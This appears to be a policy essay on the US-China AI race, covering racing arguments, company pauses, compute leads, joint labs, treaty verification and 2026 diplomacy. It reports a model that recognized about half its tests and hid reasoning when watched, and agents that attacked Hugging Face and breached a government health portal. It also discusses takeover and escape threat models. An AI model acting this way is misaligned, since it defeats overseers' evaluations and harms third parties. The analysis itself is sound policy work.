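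| 20% | 50% | 60% | 28% |

Every total in the third column is above the 30% the careless developer would have caused alone, and every total in the last column is below it. So the careful developer's own safety record matters less than what it does about its rival. To make up for the risk it adds, it has to remove about two fifths of the rival's risk in the first row and three quarters in the last.

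Assuming that the two developers' systems fail independently is pessimistic. If alignment is hard for reasons that both developers have overlooked, their systems will tend to fail together. In the extreme case, the careful developer's system fails only when the careless one's would have failed too, and the total in the first row stays at 30%. Joining would then do no harm, but it would do good only if the leader could lower the rival's risk.

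### How a leader could lower a rival's risk

A leader could give its safety methods away, as Amodei has said he would be happy to do, and rivals would have little reason to object. But this helps only if a rival was careless because it didn't know how to do better. A rival that skips tests to save time will probably skip better tests too. Sharing safety methods also doesn't require a long lead, since a company in second place can publish good safety research.

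The leader could also repair defenses before the rival's system arrives. In 2026 Anthropic came closest to doing this. It held its Mythos model back from general release from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that it had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Selected defenders, including the developers of the Firefox browser, had an early version for about four months before GLM-5.3 came close to it on one hacking test, a head start that no rival could easily have prevented.

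This is good evidence that a lead can reduce the harm from hacking, including some hacking by AI systems that have escaped. It is weaker evidence about loss of control in general, because fixing a browser does not correct an AI system's goals.

Withholding chips may delay the rival, and China has so far responded to American chip controls mainly with protests and controls of its own. But a system that arrives a year late is just as dangerous unless someone uses that year to make it safer or prepare for it. The leader might also persuade its rival to accept common rules, which would do more than a delay but would require the rival's agreement.

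Finally, the leader could use its AI to force the rival to stop. This might remove nearly all of the risk from the rival, but it is the option a rival would be least willing to accept.

### Why a rival might attack before the race ends

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept two assumptions of people who want the United States to race to superintelligence: that it would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to protect themselves. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both are true, racing is far too dangerous.

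A decisive advantage would require a very sudden jump in military power, because rivals could keep up with a gradual one. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, which rests on each nuclear power's ability to strike back after an attack. China and Russia would therefore see an American superintelligence project as a threat to their survival and have a reason to stop it before it succeeded. Amodei wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which gave China and Russia grounds for worry.

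A full nuclear attack on the United States would be suicidal, but a rival might think it could use hackers or conventional weapons against data centers and chip factories without starting a general war. Such an attack might destroy enough of them to wipe out the American lead. According to Katzke and Futerman, a country can race without running this risk only if its rivals don't understand what superintelligence could do, the project stays secret, or the rivals believe they can still win. The first condition contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed, and the size of the data centers makes the second nearly impossible.

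The third way out is a close race, but a leader that wants time for safety should avoid one. A lead of a few weeks is too short for safety work, though it alarms nobody. Two years is plenty of time, but if the leader could reach superintelligence first, a rival may decide that it has to act now. Anthropic's better scenario for 2028 has this problem if Chinese leaders take the company's forecasts seriously, because the American lead in it is long and growing.

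The second danger they describe is loss of control. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would threaten its own country's existence if it escaped. A decisive advantage also requires very rapid growth in ability, which is when people are most likely to lose control. A supporter of racing can reply that abilities may grow slowly enough for developers to correct mistakes, but slow growth would also give rivals time to catch up, so the advantage would not be decisive.

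The third danger is that the winner's own democracy may not survive. Whoever controlled such a system would have unprecedented power at home. The public would have had no say in building it, because a race demands speed and secrecy. Amodei shares much of this worry, though he thinks new laws could contain the danger.

Supporters of building first can fairly answer part of this argument by saying that a government may want a lead of several months to repair software and test models, with no plan to disarm anyone. Katzke and Futerman distinguish racing to superintelligence from keeping a general lead in technology, and they object only to the race. Their argument is therefore strong against Aschenbrenner, who expects complete dominance, and weaker against the case for a modest lead. It also gives supporters of a modest lead a reason to stop describing the prize as domination, since rivals who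 read that description may take it as a threat.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that both sides would prefer mutual restraint and would race only out of distrust, so verification could help. They think verification is feasible because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would have no role in the ordinary economy. This distinction looks less plausible than it did in 2024, because the companies automating AI research also sell the resulting models to banks, hospitals and software firms, and use many of the same data centers for research and for serving customers.

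### The broader argument against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also grant their opponents' main assumptions at first, but they rely on a wider range of dangers. They call a risk catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable moral harm, and they name five:

- misaligned AGI takes power
- people who control an obedient AGI use it to dominate others
- a country goes to war to stop a rival from building AGI
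- rapid disruptions weaken societies until one of them causes a collapse
- people gradually hand decisions over to AI until they no longer have control

These dangers depend on different assumptions, so someone who finds robot takeovers implausible still has to consider the others. If, for illustration, each of the five had an independent 3% chance of happening and racing doubled it to 6%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would rise from about 14% to 27%. Someone who believes in only two of them should still expect that chance to rise from about 6% to 12%. A supporter can dispute the size of the increase, because the paper gives reasons to think that racing increases these risks but no way to measure by how much.

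The philosophers also doubt that the first country to build AGI could be sure of dominating the others. If they are right, a country that comes second has less to fear, and racing is less worthwhile. A leader that can't dominate its rivals also can't force them to stop, so it would need gentler ways to reduce the risk they pose.

One case for racing rests on three arguments. First, AGI could cure diseases and make people much richer, so every year of delay postpones these benefits. Second, once AI starts to improve AI, progress may accelerate sharply, which makes AGI and the advantage it brings seem close. Third, alignment researchers may need the most advanced models, both to study and to help do the research. If so, slowing frontier development also slows safety work, and a pause gains little. In 2023, OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and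 use it to align stronger systems, but it disbanded the team the next year.

The argument about alignment research was probably the best of these in the past. Amodei used it in his September 2026 essay to explain why he thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and he compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he thinks researchers can now learn from the ways current models misbehave. If he is right, researchers already have much of what they need, and more capable models would add less to safety research than more time would.

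Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense if a rival is certain to race. But they argue that nobody can be certain of this, and that a country's own behavior affects what its rival does. Chinese developers' open models are good evidence that they intend to keep competing, but not that they would refuse to slow down if American developers did.

The paper defines racing as acting mainly from a wish to reach AGI first. A leader that slowed down whenever its safety work fell behind would not be racing in this sense. By autumn 2026, Amodei had said that Anthropic intended to do roughly this.

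### What companies did with their leads in 2026

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

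He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that developers in democracies then agree on common standards and speed limits, and that governments seek a global arrangement. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time for alignment. Alberto reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported the proposal, and OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators. According to thezvi, neither company has yet given evaluators an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets.

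OpenAI had already slowed down at times. When it found its Astra model was extremely good at hacking, it paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more safety tests, according to Rodriguez. The testers found that the model recognized about half of the tests as tests, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. They told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it.

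On September 28, OpenAI halted the rollout of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November. These pauses show that a leading company will sometimes give up weeks of progress for safety. The release of Astra shows that the extra time may not settle whether a model is safe, and that a company under pressure can treat that uncertainty as permission to release it.

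Anthropic announced a longer delay, of at least six weeks. On November 30, Amodei said the company had moved pre-training of its next model from November to January and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by then. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems and had set up restricted computing clusters to make its weights harder to steal, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

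Amodei also promised that for 14 days after training a new frontier model, Anthropic would not use it to develop more capable ones. He wants the law to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay postpones dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but it is small mainly because Anthropic delayed one training run and let the rest of its research continue.

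The waiting periods would do more, because they would slow down the research itself. A 14-day wait throughout the coming acceleration would postpone fully automated AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four weeks. The 60-to-90-day wait would postpone them by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively, if the rule started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. All of these figures are medians of very wide ranges.

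A pause can be useful even if dangerous abilities arrive on almost the same date. A hundred people working for six weeks do more than 11 years' worth of one person's work, and better protection against theft still helps. But a pause can make one company's model safer without giving the rest of the world much more time to prepare. The case for building first requires both the safer model and the extra time, since the leader must also do something about its rivals.

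Outsiders can't confirm much of this. Tech Trenches, a software engineer's blog, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule and that the company alone decides when the safety work is finished. In its October filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic had told investors about a delay of more than a month. The blog concludes that Anthropic probably postponed something, because false statements in such a filing carry legal risk. The 14-day rule is even harder to check, because it exempts safety research and Anthropic decides which research counts.

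Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't prove that investors welcomed the delay, but it also doesn't support the idea that markets will punish any company that slows down. Anthropic could also keep selling its latest models while it waited.

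### How much of its lead a country can spend

Amodei thinks democracies can slow down by no more than their lead. He called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks a lead should be measured in computing power rather than months. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI improves, computing power increasingly does the work of people, because a country with more of it can run more AI researchers and experiments, and more AI workers in its economy and armed forces. That country could slow down for a while and still speed up again faster than its rival.

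Parrack considers several ways this could fail. China might pool its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate. If three American companies split the American total equally, each would still have three times as much as all of China, so pooling alone would not close the gap. It would be more serious if export controls failed, because that would reduce the American advantage. The United States could also mistakenly slow down for too long.

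ChinaTalk adds that each step forward in ability takes several times as much computing as the last, so giving up computing sets a company back less than it seems. If each step takes ten times as much, a company that gives up half its computing loses about 30% of one step. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing or automated research to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. If companies only delayed the release of finished models, the real gap might stay the same or even grow, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from. The delay would give testers more time but would not slow the growth of abilities inside the companies.

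Lifland thinks that even on a generous estimate, the lead is far too short, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. He also thinks nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. He would pause AI research now to show China that the United States is serious, then try hard for an international deal. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without falling behind.

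Amodei and Lifland therefore disagree mainly about how hard alignment is. If a year or two of work would greatly reduce the danger, an American lead of several months could give developers time to do a meaningful part of it. If the work would take ten years, the lead would make almost no difference.

Faster AI progress widens a lead in ability without giving the leader more time to work on safety. METR estimated that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speedup. After seeing these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI would probably be able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers during 2027. If progress doubles in speed, a rival six months behind trails by what used to be a year's progress. The leader still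 has only six months before the rival matches its current model, though it could do more safety work in that time if AI speeds up that work too.

Slowing down also has drawbacks unrelated to China. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, warn that it could postpone cures for diseases and abundant robotic labor. They favor preparing the means now and deciding later whether to slow down. The employees' letter, which more than 1,300 people had signed when Fist and Khan wrote, asked for roughly the same thing.

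A government may also never think its lead is large enough. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and none of them had a clear answer. Many wanted tighter export controls first. She argues that fear of China's other strengths, some of them exaggerated, makes any measured lead feel too small. Getting ahead first can then become a permanent reason not to regulate. Amodei's advice to keep the lead as large as possible leaves open when to start using it to slow down.

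President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal in September, when the United States was several months ahead, and dismissed the whole episode as a conspiracy, according to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*. His refusal matters because no company can use the national lead to slow down on its own. If Anthropic stops for six months, OpenAI and Google can pass it long before any Chinese developer does. Amodei acknowledges that some of the coordination he wants among American companies is legally difficult and needs government support. Without that support, each company can slow down only by about the length of its lead over its nearest American rival, which may be a few weeks.

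## Other answers: governments, groups of countries, joint laboratories, or nobody yet

No company by itself can use the American lead to slow down, and the US government has so far refused to. Supporters of building first therefore conclude that careful developers should go ahead, since no available agreement would do better. That last claim, their sixth premise, depends on who else could build frontier AI or stop others from building it, and on whether anyone could enforce the arrangement.

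| Proposal | Who would build | Who would decide | What would stop cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| American government project | The federal government, probably with staff and chips from today's companies | The president, within limits set by Congress | Federal control of large computing clusters at home, but nothing abroad |
| Partnership of middle powers | Mid-sized economies in Europe and elsewhere, together | The members jointly | Shared ownership of the computers and models, but nothing outside the group |
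| Joint American-Chinese laboratory | A merger of one leading developer from each country | Both governments | Equal access to the world's best model and a roughly equal split of the chips that run it |
| Halt | Nobody, above an agreed limit | The members of a treaty, or a national legislature | Inspections of chips, data centers and training runs |

### A project run by the American government

The commission that advises Congress on China wanted a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). A single national project would end the race among American companies, in which each has only a few weeks to spare. The government could guard the weights like military secrets, and a president could slow the work with one order. Elected officials would set the pace, which would answer Karpf's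 complaint about Amodei.

But the project would remove one of the few checks on the government's use of AI. The Pentagon had to ask Anthropic to drop its limits, but a government with its own frontier model would not have to ask a company. Supporters can reply that Congress could write limits into the law creating the project and supervise it through committees, as it does with the intelligence agencies. Secrecy would make this difficult. Most members of Congress who voted to fund the original Manhattan Project didn't know it existed.

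A government project is also a way of racing, so it doesn't replace an agreement. But it could make an agreement easier to carry out, because a government that runs the work can stop it. At present, the US government would first have to pass a law binding several private companies.

### A partnership of middle powers

In November 2025, 29 researchers and policy experts, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposed that mid-sized economies build frontier models together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by an Oxford University group, argues that otherwise these countries must either depend on American or Chinese models, and risk the owners copying their data or cutting them off, or avoid those models and fall behind. The sudden withdrawal of Fable 5 seven months later showed that the fear of being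 cut off was reasonable.

Pooling money makes sense because training a model costs the same however many people use it. The group projects that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $1.1 billion in 2026, and that the computers for it will cost $20.6 billion. Ten countries that split the cost of the training run equally would pay $660 million each.

The shortage of chips is harder to overcome. According to the blueprint, in October 2025 the United States had computing power equal to about 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the other G7 countries combined. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, which would help a great deal, but American companies are expanding too. Abecassis and colleagues don't think the partnership needs to match American spending at first, because DeepSeek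 and Mistral came fairly close to the frontier while spending much less.

They also count on talent, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. But this figure overstates the talent available to the partnership. It includes a French researcher working in California, who would have to give up a well-paid job with better access to chips to join.

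The main safety objection is that the partnership would add another competitor. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race among five teams is usually more dangerous than a race between two. Supporters can reply that the members want reliable AI for hospitals and banks more than they want to be first, and that a frontier model of their own would earn them a say in global rules. This might make the partnership less inclined to rush than most competitors. But its members would join because they fear falling behind, and that fear could also stop them from slowing down.

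The case for building first relies on a careful democratic leader, and the partnership is another candidate for that role. This is awkward for Americans who assume the role is theirs.

### A joint American-Chinese laboratory

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that the leading country could end the AI race at any time by sharing its model. A country can copy a model at almost no cost and keep using the original, which it can't do with a missile. But it would be hard for the countries to trust each other, since either might share a weaker model and keep a better one secret.

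In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose merging a top laboratory from each country, for example OpenAI and DeepSeek, into one they call "OpenSeek". Both governments would direct their AI investment to it, giving it the best researchers and the largest stock of chips in the world. It would train one base model and fine-tune two versions, one for each country's politics and values. As long as no other laboratory was better, both governments would know that they were at the frontier.

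The two countries would also have to split the computing power used to run the models roughly equally, because a country with 10,000 times as many chips could run 10,000 times as many copies. This would be a large concession for the United States, which would have to hand over about two fifths of its share if those chips were divided in the same proportions as in the October 2025 count.

Goldstein and Salib prefer a joint laboratory to disarmament because a country that gives up frontier AI also gives up the medicines and inventions the AI might have produced, whereas a country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on schools and hospitals. They add that a joint laboratory would have less reason to cut corners on safety.

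Cheating is still the main weakness of a joint laboratory. It would reassure both governments only if neither ran a better one in secret, so they would still have to monitor each other's large data centers. Supporters would reply that a secret laboratory would struggle to beat one that already had most of the talent and chips. That is true if both governments commit most of their resources to the joint laboratory, which each would hesitate to do before it trusted the other.

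A joint laboratory also raises a moral objection, because American researchers would help build the base model for a version that the Chinese government could use for censorship and policing. China can already use its own models this way, but the joint laboratory would give it the best one available.

### A halt enforced by treaty or law

Some politicians want nobody to build the most capable systems for now. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to a November article in the magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason claimed in the headline that the bill would criminalize AI that people already use. One of Casar's priorities for the next Congress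 is now a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

Some supporters of a ban are worried by statements from inside the industry. On November 22 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Representative Yassamin Ansari shared the essay and called for a ban that "can't wait until 2027", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

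An American law would bind only developers under US jurisdiction. By estimates published in ChinaTalk, American developers could stop for about seven months before Chinese developers began to close the gap. A longer American halt would need a matching Chinese one.

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, think a treaty could never provide this. They argue that people can't agree on what "aligned" or "safe" AI means even within one country, and that governments break their promises when they feel threatened. They also argue that illiberal states would ignore the limits and catch up while the United States kept to them, so they want the United States to stay ahead instead.

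The Soviet biological weapons program, which violated the Biological Weapons Convention, is a good example of what critics of a halt fear. But that treaty had no inspections. A halt also would not require anyone to define alignment, because governments could set a numerical limit on the computing used in a training run.

Choosing the limit would still be hard. A limit of 10^26 calculations, the threshold in California's law, would stop American developers from scaling up further but let Chinese developers continue, since the largest runs behind released Chinese models have used about a fifth of that. A limit low enough to bind both would keep the United States far ahead of China because it would still have its existing models. Each government would therefore favor a different limit, even if both sincerely wanted a halt.

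### What inspectors would have to check

McBride and Thierer say that inspectors could monitor nuclear weapons because the components were scarce, expensive or bulky. They admit that frontier training is also very expensive, but expect the cost to fall quickly.

A cheat today would have to hide roughly 29,000 H100 chips to complete a training run of 10^26 calculations in 100 days, assuming each chip performs perhaps 400 trillion calculations a second in practice. That is one in eight of all the H100s counted in China in October 2025. With cooling, the chips would draw about 40 megawatts, as much as about 30,000 American homes, and would be difficult to hide from a determined inspector. But if the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a cheat would need only about 3,600 chips three years later.

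Inspectors would have to answer three questions, and each is harder than the one before.

Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, so governments could record each chip as it left the factory and later check where it was. The United States is far from doing this even for its own exports. In December 2026, Congress was still considering whether to track the advanced chips that the United States licenses for sale to China, according to UA.News' *China to engage both US parties in Congress*. The US government is investigating a chip executive for possible smuggling, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Other governments could not track the chips China makes for itself unless Beijing let inspectors into its factories.

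Satellites can spot large data centers from their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. A cheat could spread AI chips over many small sites, but training would then be slower and more complicated.

From outside, a data center that trains a forbidden model looks much like one that answers customers' questions. Inspectors would need records from the chips or the operators' software, and a way to detect false ones. They could not check only for one huge training run, because much of the computing now goes into post-training. McBride and Thierer doubt that companies would ever give foreign inspectors enough access to models, data and code. They point out that companies had refused early access even to friendly AI safety institutes.

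That has partly changed, since CAISI, AISI and METR have all examined leading companies' models or records. But METR was invited and worked on OpenAI's terms, and an arms inspector from a rival state would need far stronger rights.

Rendall and colleagues also point out that AI does not allow "easy counting" and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, though they think advanced AI could help monitor an arms control agreement. For now, governments could probably detect a very large secret project if they agreed to count chips and admit inspectors to data centers, but they could not reliably detect a small project or a company that used permitted chips for forbidden research.

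### Whether China is racing for superintelligence

An agreement would be easier to reach if China weren't trying to build superintelligence first. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the race is largely a story told in the West. He says the strong version of that story assumes that AI will speed up AI research and that a leader could then keep its advantage indefinitely. He disputes the claim that China is already racing for such an advantage, though he calls it "plausible" that AI will at some point allow a lasting global one (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*).

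Rendall and colleagues reach a similar view in October 2026, writing that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They think that if the United States raced, China might win, the race might cause a war, or both countries might lose control of what they built.

The second risk they describe could arise even if nobody attacks a data center. Governments under pressure to act quickly might hand more military decisions to AI, possibly including nuclear ones. The Soviet "dead hand" launch system is a precedent for this. And because nobody can count AI the way they count missiles, both sides might enter a crisis believing they would win. One of them might not know that hackers had already crippled its defenses. They acknowledge that some experts, including the political scientist James Fearon, think countermeasures would protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence.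 But a government that feared they wouldn't might still fire early.

Some evidence supports the opposite reading of China. According to Amadori and colleagues, China has aimed since 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective. Abecassis and colleagues put expected Chinese spending on AI infrastructure in 2025 at nearly $100 billion, about a third of the American figure. An Atlantic Council analyst told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI that lets it decide faster than its enemies.

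Most of this evidence fits more than one explanation. A government that wanted AI in every factory and hospital would also spend $100 billion on data centers. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for how widely people and businesses use AI, which suggests that adoption was the priority. Chinese companies also publish many of their best weights, which would be odd if the country were racing in secret.

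China's chip purchases suggest the same. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it can legally buy, because it was trying to build its own. A government that expected superintelligence to decide everything within two years would probably buy every chip it could get. Beijing seems to care more about not depending on American suppliers, although Chinese developers short of chips may well disagree.

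It is fairly clear that Chinese companies are competing at the frontier, but much less clear that the state has organized a race to superintelligence. This could change quickly. The export controls that Beijing proposed in October show that it now treats its strongest models as strategic assets. A secret government program might also leave little public evidence.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

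The US and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue, and Bessent said one aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Before the summit, the two countries had agreed on little beyond a statement by Xi and Biden in November 2024 that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

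In September, when Xi visited Washington, the two governments formally set up the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese text calling it the "AI Dialogue". The difference in names means little, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI.

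The announcement gave no date for opening the incident channel and did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). The two governments would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably hire technical staff. He suggested that an agent breaking into websites in either country might meet that threshold.

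The United States has only partly taken the first step, since California requires such reports but federal law does not. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, VOA reports. If an American AI agent breached a Chinese hospital's systems, officials in Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick message from Washington could prevent a crisis.

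On November 10 Bessent said the governments also expected to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and Bessent announced afterward that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved.

The promise is broader than the one Xi made to Biden, but neither government put it in a written statement, and for now it rests on Bessent's description of a conversation. China's foreign ministry said only that the countries should keep AI under human control, and named no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. It is also unclear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans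 in charge of military AI* adds that neither side has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

Officials had scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for November 27, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). There appears to be no public account of that session, so it is unclear whether it took place. Other contacts continued. American and Chinese military officials met twice in November to discuss crises and unsafe encounters, and in early December Trump and Xi were days away from their fourth meeting of the year, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

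None of this limits what either country may build. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can support. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their belief in AI's competitive value makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together" (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

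### Wider international bodies

China wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, a foreign ministry spokesman said in Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ* (2026). It has founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which it first proposed in July 2025. At a conference in the city in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, according to Asia Times (2026). Such groups can spread training and technical help and give their members a voice, but they can't restrain American developers unless the United States joins.

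Britain is trying to bring the United States and China into one agreement on AI. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the country would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, to which both belong, to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. These proposals are closer to common safety rules than to a halt in AI development, which may make them easier to accept.

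President Trump will be hard to persuade. In Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, although he also told Fox News that both he and Xi wanted regulations.

### Whether a large lead would make agreement easier

Anthropic thinks a large American lead would improve the prospects for safety talks. Aschenbrenner went further in 2024, writing that once the United States was clearly going to win, China would "know their only option is to come to the table". He argued that Washington could then offer China safety from interference and a share of the benefits in return for not building superintelligence.

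A simple example shows what this gets right. Suppose the winner of the race gets 100 points and the loser gets nothing, but each country loses 20 points by racing because of the risk of disaster. The two could instead agree to split the 100 points.

| Who thinks what | United States expects from racing | China expects from racing | Is there a deal both prefer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both think the US has a 90% chance | 70 | -10 | Yes, if the US gets more than 70 |
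| Both think the odds are even | 30 | 30 | Yes, including an equal split |
| Each thinks it has a 75% chance itself | 55 | 55 | No, because together they want 110 |

Disagreement about who would win prevents a deal here. Such disagreement is more likely when the race is close, and McGuire sees a version of it now, since China trails but is near enough to believe it can catch up. A clear American lead could end the disagreement.

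But the example assumes that the leader keeps its word. Under Aschenbrenner's plan, China would stop building in return for American promises that it couldn't enforce once the United States became too strong to resist. The larger the American lead, the less China could rely on those promises, and a Chinese government that saw this coming might prefer sabotage to a deal. Amadori and colleagues point out that even people who want to negotiate from a winning position don't usually predict with confidence that democracies will win.

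Nuclear history gives critics some support. In 1946, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. The first treaty to limit the two countries' long-range missiles came in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal. By then, satellites also let each side count the other's launchers, so equality may not have been the main reason for the treaty.

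A lead can also make the country that has it less willing to compromise. In the first row of the table, the United States would reject an equal split that it would have accepted at even odds. Trump behaved much like this in September 2026. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* reports that he agreed to the incident channel but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent, who leads the talks with China, likewise says American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

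Supporters of building first are right that no agreement to limit frontier AI was available at the end of 2026. But they can't attribute that to China alone, because neither the American nor the Chinese government is known to have offered the other a limit with inspections, and the American president had publicly rejected the idea of global rules.
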